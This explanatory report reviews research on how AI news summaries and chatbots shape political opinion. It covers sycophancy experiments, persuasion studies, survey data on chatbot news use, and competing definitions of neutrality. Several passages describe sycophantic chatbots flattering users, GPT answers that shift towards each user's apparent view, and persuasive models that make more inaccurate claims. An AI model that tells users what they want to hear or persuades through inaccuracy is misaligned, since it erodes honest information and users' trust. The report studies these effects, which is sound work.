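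Flattery may also hide slant. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which people talked to chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. The agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People tended to see these chatbots as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If users judge news chatbots the same way, those that tell each person what they want to hear will get the best ratings for fairness.

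Flattery from a language model may not always drive people further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people don't prefer more sycophantic advice, and don't choose AI advice more often for the tasks where it is more polarising. AI advice also had greater depolarising effects among people who used AI more often. These findings concern advice on decisions, though, which is quite different from a news summary.

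### Whether readers notice

Readers can more easily discount a slant they can see. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people perceive slanted rewrites of a real news story about local emergency managers who no longer expected much help from FEMA, the American disaster agency. The experiment used the most realistic news text of any discussed here, but it didn't measure opinions about FEMA, so it can only show how people judged and felt about the story.

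Language models rewrote the article in four versions. Each version had a neutral or highly emotional tone, and either gave at least two perspectives or promoted one and left out the rest. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original. All the readers rated, from 1 to 7, how biased and trustworthy the article was, and whether its arguments favoured one side.

| Version | Biased | Trustworthy | Arguments one-sided |
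|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral tone, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral tone, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Emotional tone, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Emotional tone, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

People gave the one-sided and balanced versions almost the same ratings for one-sidedness, so they barely noticed when a whole side of the story was missing. The largest gap in the table is in perceived bias, between the emotional and neutral versions of the balanced article, and it just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

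Emotional language did change how people felt. On a five-point scale, disgust was 2.62 among readers of the original article and 3.36 among readers of either emotional version. Anxiety was 2.84 among readers of the original and 3.53 among readers of the version that was both emotional and one-sided. So people reacted to the article's tone without clearly concluding that it was biased.

This result fits the idea that omissions are hard to spot, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. With 45 readers per version, a comparison of two versions would usually miss any difference smaller than about d = 0.4. The quality of the answers is a bigger worry. Participants rated every version as quite biased and one-sided but also quite trustworthy, which is odd. The researchers rejected 115 of the 225 sets of written comments, including some hotel reviews and some clearly AI-generated text, but kept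 those participants' ratings. If many participants clicked near the top of every scale without reading, the four versions would get similar scores even if an attentive reader could easily tell them apart.

### What a label changes

One possible safeguard is to tell readers that a machine wrote the text, and the European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether such labels reduce persuasion. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message, with any factual errors corrected, about a policy that gets little attention, such as paying college athletes or importing medicines. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message and another that a human policy expert had. They told a third group nothing about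 the author.

Support for the policies moved by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. The gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way. The AI label might have weakened the message's effect by up to about a fifth, but not by much more. People generally believed what they were told about the author. Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

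(The 9.74 points are the change from before to after reading. No group skipped the message, so some of the change may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This doesn't affect the comparison between labels.)

The wording of the label may have helped the message, because "expert AI model" recommends the source as well as disclosing it. A plain "written by AI" might have made people more cautious. But other experiments also found effects when summaries were labelled as AI-written. Karell and colleagues told half of their readers whether a person or an AI had written the summaries, and the advantage in recall was about the same with and without the label. Xu and colleagues' search summaries carried the heading "AI Overview", as Google's do, and still moved attitudes.

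Khatiwada and colleagues write in their abstract that disclosing a language model's involvement modestly improved trust, but in their results, average trust fell by about 0.26 points (d = 0.21) after people learned that a model had changed the article. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers also showed people the original article before asking for the second rating. People may have lost trust because they could now see what the model had changed, which a label alone wouldn't show them.

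Labels work better on pictures than on text. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The difference makes sense because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, so learning that a model made it removes the evidence. An argument about importing medicines is equally sound whoever wrote it. Likewise, a label on an accurate summary gives the reader no reason to doubt its facts, and it doesn't show which facts are missing.

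Warning people about a model's motives may reduce its persuasiveness more than telling them that a model wrote the text. In the experiment on perceived political bias, warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly showed people a general warning before a conversation with a model that was trying to change their minds, and found that the warning helped protect them against persuasion. Both kinds of warning tell people that the text may be meant to change their views, which a label such as "AI Overview" doesn't.

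### Chatbots that try to persuade

For comparison, much larger experiments have tested models that were told to change people's minds. They show how much further a model can move opinion with that instruction.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared in the journal Science, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In some conditions, people read a 200-word persuasive message instead. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The researchers give the gaps as 2.94 and 3.60 points on a 100-point scale, so the sizes of the two effects follow:

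message alone, GPT-4o: 2.94 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points

conversation, GPT-4o: 7.2 + 2.9 ≈ 10.1 points

Converting the other experiments' scales to 100 points allows a rough comparison. Shu and colleagues' scale runs from 1 to 5, a range of 4 points, so a shift of 0.10 equals 2.5 points on a 100-point scale.

| What people read or did | Compared with | Shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Default history summaries (Shu and colleagues) | Wikipedia | 2.5 |
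| Liberal history summaries (Shu and colleagues) | Wikipedia | 5 |
| One-sided search summary (Xu and colleagues) | The same results without it | 7.5 to 8 |
| 200-word persuasive message (Hackenburg and colleagues) | No persuasion | About 7 |
| Persuasive conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | No persuasion | About 10 |

The default summaries moved opinion roughly a quarter as far as a conversation with a chatbot trying to persuade. This probably understates the summaries' effect, because their readers were compared with people who had read another account of the same events, while Hackenburg and colleagues' control group had no persuasive conversation. The questions also differed, and asking about strikes in general after a story about one strike is a more demanding test than asking about the exact claim a chatbot has just defended.

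The one-sided search summary had about the same effect as the persuasive message. The two texts were probably quite similar, which makes the result less surprising. A model told to emphasise only the benefits of raw milk will write much the same thing as a model told to persuade people to drink it. Readers see the two texts differently, though, because one looks like an advert and the other looks like a search engine's answer.

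Persuasion of this kind works mainly through information. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values, and the most effective was telling the model to provide facts and evidence. That moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, though the underlying correlation is very uncertain (plausible range 0.05 to 0.99). Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. These results fit the research on framing, in which new facts mattered more than word choice, and suggest that a news chatbot could influence its users without special rhetorical skill.

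Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. According to the think tank AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Donald Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political adverts in earlier tests, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

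Participants in that study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out. People who ask a chatbot for the news don't expect an argument, so they may be less wary, but they may also pay less attention than someone paid to debate. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same one-sided text and telling one group that it is a summary and the other that it is an attempt to persuade.

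Unlike the experiments with summaries, the persuasion experiments also measured the effect after a delay. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of the conversations with GPT-4o remained. The effect of a summary may fade faster, because a summary takes a minute to read and requires no reply.

More persuasive models now exist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. But wherever Hackenburg and colleagues' methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. Rand, who worked on both the Nature and Science studies, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. One version of GPT-4o, when instructed to use information, made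 more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. A model that needs that many arguments for one side may run out of good ones. A news summary needs only five or six facts, and most events provide that many true ones for either side.

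## What changes when one system informs a very large audience?

In the experiment with history summaries, GPT-4o's default versions shifted readers' opinions by 0.14 standard deviations, a small change for one person. The effect on a country depends on how many people get their news from a model and whether the slant is in the same direction for all of them.

### How many people get news from a model

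Most people who use chatbots don't use them for news. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 51 percent of people across six countries use an AI system such as ChatGPT every week, but only 9 percent use one for news, up from 3 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025.

A larger survey, covering 48 countries and territories, gives a similar result. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, reports that 10 percent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. The rate is 14 percent in South Korea and 4 percent in Britain. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 17 percent of the youngest adults use chatbots this way, compared with 5 percent of the oldest, and that only 1 percent of people say AI is their main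 source of news.

In a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 15 percent of American adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 percent in 2025, while 65 percent said they never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). The Reuters Institute found no increase in the United States, but it surveyed people months earlier and asked about weekly use, a stricter measure. Only 8 percent of Americans said they were asking chatbots for information about the 2026 election (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

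AI search summaries have a much larger audience. In Pew's August survey, 77 percent of American adults said they saw them at least sometimes, and 59 percent said they saw them often or extremely often, up from 45 percent a year before (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Seven in ten also get news from search engines at least sometimes (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*).

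Multiplying those two figures would not give the audience for AI-written news. Google restricts its summaries on searches for breaking news, though it shows them for background questions such as how a conflict started. Some people also scroll past the summaries. In February 2026, 60 percent of American adults said they ever read AI search summaries, according to the Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026).

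### How many click through

A reader who opens the source article can see what a summary left out. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42 percent told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the source. The figure was 44 percent for people who get news from search engines and 36 percent for those who get it from social media.

The same survey found that 4 percent of all respondents in 27 countries and territories regularly click through from a chatbot. This figure is easy to misread because 91 percent of respondents don't use chatbots for news at all. Dividing 4 by the remaining 9 gives about 44 percent of those who do, which fits the first figure.

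In a British survey by the polling company Ipsos, only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). A publishers' association released the survey, and publishers have an interest in showing that chatbots take readers away from them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that about a third of people in six countries said they consistently click on the source links in AI search summaries, while 28 percent said they rarely or never do. These figures are self-reported, and people probably overstate how often they click.

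Lieb (2025) reports in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that people who saw an AI summary in March 2025 clicked on links to other websites less often than people who didn't. Some of that difference may come from the searches themselves, since simple factual questions are easy to summarise and unlikely to require visiting another page.

Clicking through to the article is also a weak protection against slant. Chatbot users are more likely than search users to say they click to verify the news or to learn about its source. But to notice slant in an accurate summary, they would have to read enough of the article to see which facts the summary left out, and the chatbot would still have chosen the article.

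### Why a shared lean doesn't average out

Suppose that 20 newspapers have equally many readers, and that each one's lean on some issue is an independent random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some newspapers lean left and others right, so much of the slant cancels. The average lean across all readers has a standard deviation of

1 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.22

If everyone instead reads one system, with a lean drawn in the same way, there are no other leans to offset it and the standard deviation is 1. The chance that the public's news leans by more than 0.5 in either direction is then 62 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the 20 newspapers.

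If each of 20 newspapers is as slanted as a single system would be, an individual reader is no better off with a newspaper than with the system. But the system pushes everyone in the same direction, so it is more likely to move the country's average opinion than the newspapers, which push their readers in different directions and are more likely to leave people disagreeing.

Real newspapers aren't independent. Many print the same agency copy, which is how one style rule at the Associated Press could change the language of newspapers all over the United States. If the leans of n equally popular sources have an average correlation of r, the standard deviation of the overall lean is

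√(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

For 20 newspapers with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 0.58, so the contrast with a single system is smaller than in the first calculation.

Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, worry that a few dominant companies could limit the range of opinion people see, and recommend competition policy as one remedy. The formula shows that more competition would help much less if the chatbots all gave nearly the same account of the news. Five equally popular chatbots with unrelated leans would have an overall lean of 0.45. If their leans had a correlation of 0.8, the overall lean would be 0.92, and even a thousand such chatbots would only reduce it to 0.89.

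Independent outlets also make it more likely that somebody reports an awkward fact. Suppose that each outlet has a 30 percent chance of mentioning that the bodies in a hospital were civilians. With 20 independent outlets, the chance that at least one mentions it is

1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 99.9 percent

With a single system it is 30 percent. Of the three outlets that covered the battle in Samarra, only Al Jazeera opened with the bodies, but that was enough for readers and rival reporters to ask about them. People can ask a chatbot such questions too, and 42 percent of those who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, but they would need some idea of what was missing.

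### An estimate for a whole country

Suppose that the public is evenly divided on an issue, that attitudes follow a bell curve, and that everyone who reads a slanted summary moves by d = 0.14 in the same direction. Support among those readers rises from 50 percent to about 55.6 percent. If a tenth of the public reads the summary and half of the shift lasts, national support changes by

0.10 × 0.5 × 5.6 ≈ 0.3 points

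or about 3 people in every 1,000. Two ordinary polls would almost certainly miss such a change. To have a good chance of detecting it, each poll would need around 500,000 people, and Pew's August survey had 5,166.

The calculation assumes that the readers are typical of the public, that all of them read about this issue, and that they read one summary and no competing account. If only one in five chatbot users asks about the issue, the 0.3 points fall to 0.06. On an issue with 80 percent support, the same d would add only 3.7 points among readers instead of 5.6, because fewer people are close to the dividing line. The 0.14 comes from summaries of obscure historical events, so a summary of familiar news would probably have a smaller effect.

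Repetition could instead raise the estimate. The table gives the change in national support for three audience sizes. In the middle column, repeated summaries only stop the original shift from fading. In the last column, each new summary adds another 0.14, but half of the accumulated shift fades before the next summary, so the total levels off at 0.14 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.28.

| Share of the public exposed | One summary, half the shift lasts | Repetition maintains the shift | Repetition adds to the shift |
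|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points | 0.06 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 1.4 points | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |

The first row roughly matches the people whose main source of news is AI, and the second matches those who get news from a chatbot every week. The third is a guess at how many people AI search summaries could reach if search engines showed them for most news. The last figure in that row, 5.5 points, would be a large change for any country, but it requires half the public to read the same slant repeatedly without hearing the other side.

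The middle column is probably closer to the truth than the last one. In research on news frames, repeating a frame over several weeks helped its effect last but didn't make it much larger. However, that research used articles framed by people, and the experiments with AI summaries were too short to show whether a chatbot's slant builds up over months of use.

Those studies of frames mostly repeated one frame on one subject, but a chatbot could also repeat a general lean across different subjects. It might describe a strike, a wage dispute and a factory closure with the same slant, and a user who never read two summaries on the same subject could still gradually come to think better of trade unions. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to differently slanted chatbots for several months and ask their views on subjects that had come up only indirectly.

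### How alike the systems are

The table's larger figures also assume that people who use different systems get the same slant. The audit of browser summaries offers some evidence on this, because three browsers summarised the same 13,777 articles. Xia and colleagues found that the browsers differed in how much they changed the articles but agreed on the direction:

| Browser | Pro-Republican articles softened | Anti-Republican articles softened | Angry articles toned down |
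|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 53% | 24% | 73% |
| Chrome | 40% | 24% | 53% |
| Comet | 31% | 20% | 42% |

Every browser softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them, so switching browsers would make this pattern weaker or stronger but would not remove it.

This pattern may come from the articles, which were the same for all three models, so it doesn't prove that the models share a political lean. The percentages are also averages, so two browsers could each soften a third of the articles without softening the same ones.

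Chatbots that search for their own sources could differ more. In the tests with BBC stories, Grok cited the BBC in over a quarter of its answers and Claude never did. But one man's obscure election site turned up in the answers of both ChatGPT and Copilot, so two companies' systems can pick up the same slant from the same page. A more direct test would be to ask several chatbots the same news questions, record which facts each one included, and calculate how strongly their choices correlate. That correlation could be used as r in the formula.

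### Other sources and tailored answers

The people who now get news from chatbots are probably among the hardest to mislead this way. The Reuters Institute classifies 38 percent of them as "news lovers", compared with 22 percent of all respondents, and finds they are far more likely than others to use several outlets. So they will often see competing accounts, which can cancel a frame's effect. Many presumably already have firm opinions.

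That protection depends on who starts using chatbots for news. A quarter of the Reuters Institute's respondents are casual users, who typically get news only once a week and have little interest in it. If chatbots become their usual source, few will have read about a given story anywhere else.

The other sources may also not be fully independent of the chatbot. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is. If a chatbot tells a user to distrust a newspaper, the newspaper's account will do less to counter the chatbot's own.

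Personalised answers could mean that readers don't all get the same slant. In the scripted conversations about abortion, GPT's answers moved towards whatever view the user seemed to hold. Suppose one half of the public supports a policy by 60 to 40 and the other half opposes it by the same margin. If a chatbot moves each half by 0.14 standard deviations further in the direction it already leans, support becomes about 65 percent in one half and 35 percent in the other. The national figure stays at 50 percent, but the gap between the halves grows from 20 points to about 31.

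Kuenzler and Schmid warn about both this outcome and a narrower range of opinion. A chatbot can't cause both among the same people on the same issue, because answers that suit each user's views will differ between users. The greater danger probably varies by subject. On climate change, for example, most of the systems in those conversations didn't adapt to the user.

### Could summaries bring partisans closer together?

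A system that tones down partisan articles might narrow political divisions. Suppose one person reads only left-leaning articles, each scored −1, and another reads only right-leaning articles, each scored +1. Both then switch to browser summaries, and each article that the browser softens scores 0. With Chrome's softening rates from the audit, the first reader's news would average −0.70 and the second's +0.72, so the gap would shrink from 2 to 1.42.

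Edge would shrink it further, to 1.13. But because Edge softened right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones, the midpoint between the two readers would also move left by about 0.1. A widely used system could therefore reduce polarisation while also shifting a country's average opinion, and people who wanted less polarisation might not notice the shift.

Xia and colleagues measured texts but not readers' opinions, so their audit can't show whether readers on the two sides would come to agree more. Some partisans also read an outlet for its anger and may not want a button that removes it.

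## Can neutral presentation be defined and measured?

The audit of browser summaries counted a move towards the political centre as an improvement, while the FIFO benchmark compared models with the BBC's own writers. A summary can do well on one of those tests and badly on the other, because people who call a summary neutral may mean quite different things. For the Port Ellery fare rise, the main candidates are:

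| Standard | What a neutral summary would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the source article | Keep the article's balance of facts and its tone | Repeats any slant in the article |
| Equal treatment of political sides | Treat supporters and opponents of the fare rise alike | Ignores which side has the better case |
| Proportion to the weight of evidence | Give each claim the space its evidence deserves | Somebody has to weigh the evidence |
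| Agreement with expert editors | Resemble what experienced editors would write | Editors disagree, and may share a lean |
| Approval by readers on all sides | Satisfy both supporters and opponents | Readers can't see what is missing |

Fidelity is the easiest of these to check, because the source article is available for comparison. In a similar comparison, Haider and colleagues had a language model rate the political lean of headlines and articles separately, on the same scale. They found that headlines leaned more towards Republicans than the articles below them. The gap was widest in business news, where the articles were fairly neutral. Detecting this difference doesn't require knowing what perfectly neutral business news looks like. But a faithful summary of a hostile article is also hostile, so fidelity doesn't help someone who reads slanted articles.

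Expert judgement could catch slant in the article too, if the experts agreed. The closest evidence comes from Haider and colleagues, who had three doctoral students in communication rate the lean of 50 articles. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.76, so one student's ratings accounted for a bit over half of the variation in another's (0.76² ≈ 0.58). That is decent agreement, but the students were rating existing articles and would probably have disagreed more if they had each had to write the neutral version.

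### Equal space for unequal evidence

Within one story, treating people equally can conflict with giving claims space in proportion to the evidence. Suppose two candidates debate climate policy. They disagree about whether to tax carbon, and one of them also denies that the climate is changing. A chatbot that treats the candidates equally gives each of them 50 words on each question.

Giving both candidates equal space seems fair on the tax, since the answer depends partly on how people weigh costs today against harm later. But nearly all the evidence shows that the climate is changing, and a reader who assumes that space reflects evidence will think scientists are evenly split. A summary in proportion to the evidence would give one candidate's denial a few words and say that it is wrong. That candidate's supporters would then rightly complain that the chatbot had treated the two candidates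 differently, so no wording can both treat the candidates equally and reflect the evidence.

Giving equal space to unequal evidence is called false balance, or "bothsidesism". Haider and colleagues distinguish neutrality from lack of bias for this reason. Anyone can judge from the text alone whether an article leans towards a party, but to judge whether it is biased, they also need to know what is true. If the facts favour one side, an article with no lean is biased.

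People can also wrongly accuse a balanced answer of false balance. In an experiment on chatbots' political answers, one participant objected to a balanced reply about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Whether the state should help pay for private schools is largely a question of values, so the objection looks more like a strong opinion than evidence of false balance.

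A practical compromise is for a summary to follow the evidence on factual questions, such as whether the higher fare will bring in $9 million, and to treat both sides alike on questions of values, such as whether saving evening buses justifies charging poor riders more. But many sentences mix facts and values, and people who disagree about values often disagree about which sources to trust on the facts.

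### Why both sides see bias

Asking readers whether a report is fair is an imperfect test of neutrality because people with strong opinions on an issue tend to see balanced coverage as biased against their side. The psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper made this "hostile media effect" well known in 1985, when they showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American television reports on a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side.

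Editors sometimes say that complaints from both sides prove they got the balance right. A simple model shows why that doesn't follow. Let s be a report's true slant, positive if it favours the fare rise. Supporters of the rise perceive the report as a points less favourable than it is, and opponents perceive it as b points more favourable. Then

supporters' sense of hostility = a − s

opponents' sense of hostility = b + s

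If a and b are both 2, every report with a slant between −2 and +2 draws complaints from both sides. The two sides are equally unhappy when

s = (a − b) ÷ 2

which is zero if they are equally sensitive. But if a is 3 and b is 1, they are equally unhappy with a report that leans one point towards supporters. A newsroom or a chatbot that aims for equal complaints will therefore favour whichever side takes offence more easily.

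Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, still propose approval as the definition of political neutrality for AI. They argue that the point of neutrality, for an AI as for a mediator, is to keep both sides' trust. Under their definition, a response can be neutral only if no other response gets higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. Among the responses that meet this condition, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

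To test this, they took 200 questions about 20 disputed American policies, mostly from real Reddit posts, and collected eight AI responses to each question. In total, 7,434 Americans each stated their position on four of the issues and rated one response on each issue. The scores below are averaged over all 20 issues and run from 0 (strong disagreement with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (strong agreement).

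| Response | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced response came closest to the definition on 60 percent of the issues. Equal approval isn't enough, because a chatbot that annoyed everybody equally would also achieve it. Grok's default response got almost equal approval from the two sides, but on 19 of the 20 issues another response did better with one side and no worse with the other.

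The results are encouraging for the idea that the two sides can share a source of information, and they suggest that neither side was much more sensitive than the other on average. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when they got the balanced response instead of one that argued their side. Another result casts doubt on how well readers judge fairness. When Stray and colleagues asked people whether a response was fair instead of whether they approved of it, a response that argued only the reader's own side scored about as well as the balanced one.

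For a news summary, the bigger problem is omission. In the experiment with rewritten articles about the disaster agency FEMA, readers barely noticed when a whole side of the story was missing. Stray and colleagues expect partisans to object to weak or misleading arguments, which would push chatbots towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Such objections could help with familiar arguments about gun control, but are less likely to help with a transit vote, where people on both sides may approve of a summary because neither side knows the missing fact.

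### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be fully neutral. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why nothing meets that definition:

- The ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some viewpoints reject.
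- The midpoint between left and right is a moderate position, which is also a political position.
- Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden.
- Models learn from text and ratings by people who have opinions, and their answers vary at random, so even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes give a slanted answer.

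Neutrality can't mean leaving everyone's opinions unchanged either. As Stray and colleagues point out, a chatbot with that aim would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

Fisher and colleagues reply to their own argument with a point from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A developer who can't make a chatbot perfectly neutral can still make it more neutral. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Applied to a chatbot that delivers news, these would be roughly as follows:

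| Approximation | What the chatbot or developer does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss the story | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | Gives related facts without answering | Frustrating, and the facts may still hint at an answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents every reasonable view | Long answers and false balance |
| Output transparency | Labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may still persuade |
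| Uniform neutrality | Answers all users, and questions about all parties, in the same way | Ignores what a user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Matches the user's own lean | Reinforces what the user already thinks |
| System transparency | Publishes the model's known leans | Awareness of a lean may not stop it working |
| Neutrality through diversity | Leaves users to choose among systems with different leans | Contradictory answers, and users need to know the leans |

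The reply refutes the claim that trying is pointless. Even without an exact neutral point, most people could agree that the five-fact Port Ellery selection that matched the full list was more neutral than either slanted summary. But the eight techniques don't all produce the same kind of neutrality. Refusal and reasonable pluralism are close to opposites, and a chatbot designed to mirror its user violates uniform neutrality. "More neutral" therefore has a meaning only once the developer has picked a standard. Neutrality through diversity also requires systems that lean in different directions, but Fisher and colleagues note that most current models lean towards liberal positions.

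### Labelling the news

Haider and colleagues' Media Bias Detector measures features of the text that people with different politics can agree on. It doesn't score bias, which avoids the problem of defining neutrality. Wang and colleagues, who described an earlier version of the tool, explain that a bias score needs a true value to compare with, and that people who call an article biased are usually comparing it with their own opinion.

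A program records the homepages of 21 major American and British news outlets (originally ten) five times a day and picks out the most prominent articles. Language models, mainly GPT-4o, then label each article's topic, type (report, analysis or opinion), tone and political lean. Tone runs from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive), and lean from −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican). The models also label each sentence as a fact, an opinion, a quotation or something in between, and record which party it mentions.

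Finally, the system groups articles about the same event and, within each group, collects sentences that state the same fact. The resulting list of reported facts shows which facts each outlet left out.

To validate the model's ratings, the three doctoral students rated articles without seeing its answers. The model's ratings of lean had an average correlation of 0.80 with theirs, slightly higher than the students' correlation with each other. The results for tone were similar, but agreement on the tone of single sentences was weaker, both among people and between people and the model.

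These are good results, but a correlation can't show whether the zero point is in the right place. If people rate three articles −2, 0 and +2 and a model rates them −3, −1 and +1, the correlation is 1, although the model places every article one point further toward the Democratic end than people do. The 50 test articles were also spread evenly from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican. Most news is closer to the middle, where differences are harder to judge, so agreement on a typical day's articles may well be lower.

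The detector's findings for 2024 are mostly about selection. Across the ten outlets, articles about who was winning the presidential race outnumbered articles about all policy issues combined by more than four to one. Most topics had a negative tone on average, especially politics. Lean also varied by topic within outlets. The New York Times leaned left on the environment but was close to neutral on technology. The Wall Street Journal seemed the most neutral outlet overall, probably because it published so much business news. An outlet can therefore look neutral on average because of the subjects it covers, and the same could happen with a chatbot whose users mostly ask about sport and the weather.

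The lean label has a similar problem because it measures whether an article fits a party's concerns. GPT-4o therefore tends to rate sympathetic articles about social justice movements as Democratic even if they don't mention a party. A chatbot's accurate summary of such a movement's march could get a Democratic score just because of its subject.

Researchers could use the detector on news summaries by rating each summary and its source article on the same scale, as Haider and colleagues did with headlines. Lean and tone scores would miss an omitted fact if leaving it out changed neither score, and Haider and colleagues say that the tool can't detect false equivalence in a single article. The lists of facts are more promising, because they would show which widely reported facts a summary left out. But they include only facts that at least one outlet reported, so if every newspaper ignores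 the possibility of negotiation before a war, the list will omit it too.

### What a reader would conclude

Another approach is to ask what a text leads people to believe. *RCMN* (Reader-Centric Misleadingness Understanding; Yi, 2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports, whether or not each statement in it is true. One of its examples is a post that gives accurate poverty figures for the presidencies of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Readers would probably conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it, because the post doesn't mention the pandemic or the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures.

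The framework describes each message along five dimensions: how it misleads, what readers are likely to conclude, what the evidence supports, how much emotion it arouses, and whether it seems intended to inform, persuade or distort. Yi applied it to 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had examined, mostly from politicians and social media. Among those with an identified way of misleading, the most common were:

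| How the message misleads | Share |
|---|---|
| A conclusion the evidence doesn't support | 24.8% |
| Exaggeration or distorted numbers | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% |
| Real material in the wrong context | 11.2% |
| Wrong attribution | 7.5% |

Since fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look false, omission is probably more common among misleading messages in general than it is here.

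Yi also tested whether five language models could recover these labels from a claim and a short description of its context, without the evidence. They were very good at predicting the conclusion readers were supposed to draw, with the worst model fully matching the reference answer 84 percent of the time and the best 97 percent. They were much worse at identifying how a message misled, especially when it left out information or took it out of context. A model judging a news summary would therefore need to see the source article and preferably other coverage too.

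The framework's main weakness is that nobody asked readers what they concluded from the messages. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the labels, including the likely interpretation, and a few annotators checked them. Models' predictions of what readers will conclude are therefore scored against those labels, not against readers' actual conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the five models tested, and it got the best scores on emotion and intent, perhaps because its own drafts shaped the correct answers. The data contain only 63 messages that weren't misleading, too few to show how often a model would wrongly call a fair summary misleading.

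The definition still suits news summaries, and researchers could test it on real people. They could give one group a summary and another the full article, then use a retelling task like the one in the experiment on police killings. This would reveal omissions that readers can't see, but not slant that the summary and the article share.

### The developers' tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from a charged liberal one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, refusing without good reason, and asymmetric coverage. OpenAI defines asymmetric coverage as emphasising one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user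 hasn't asked for only one.

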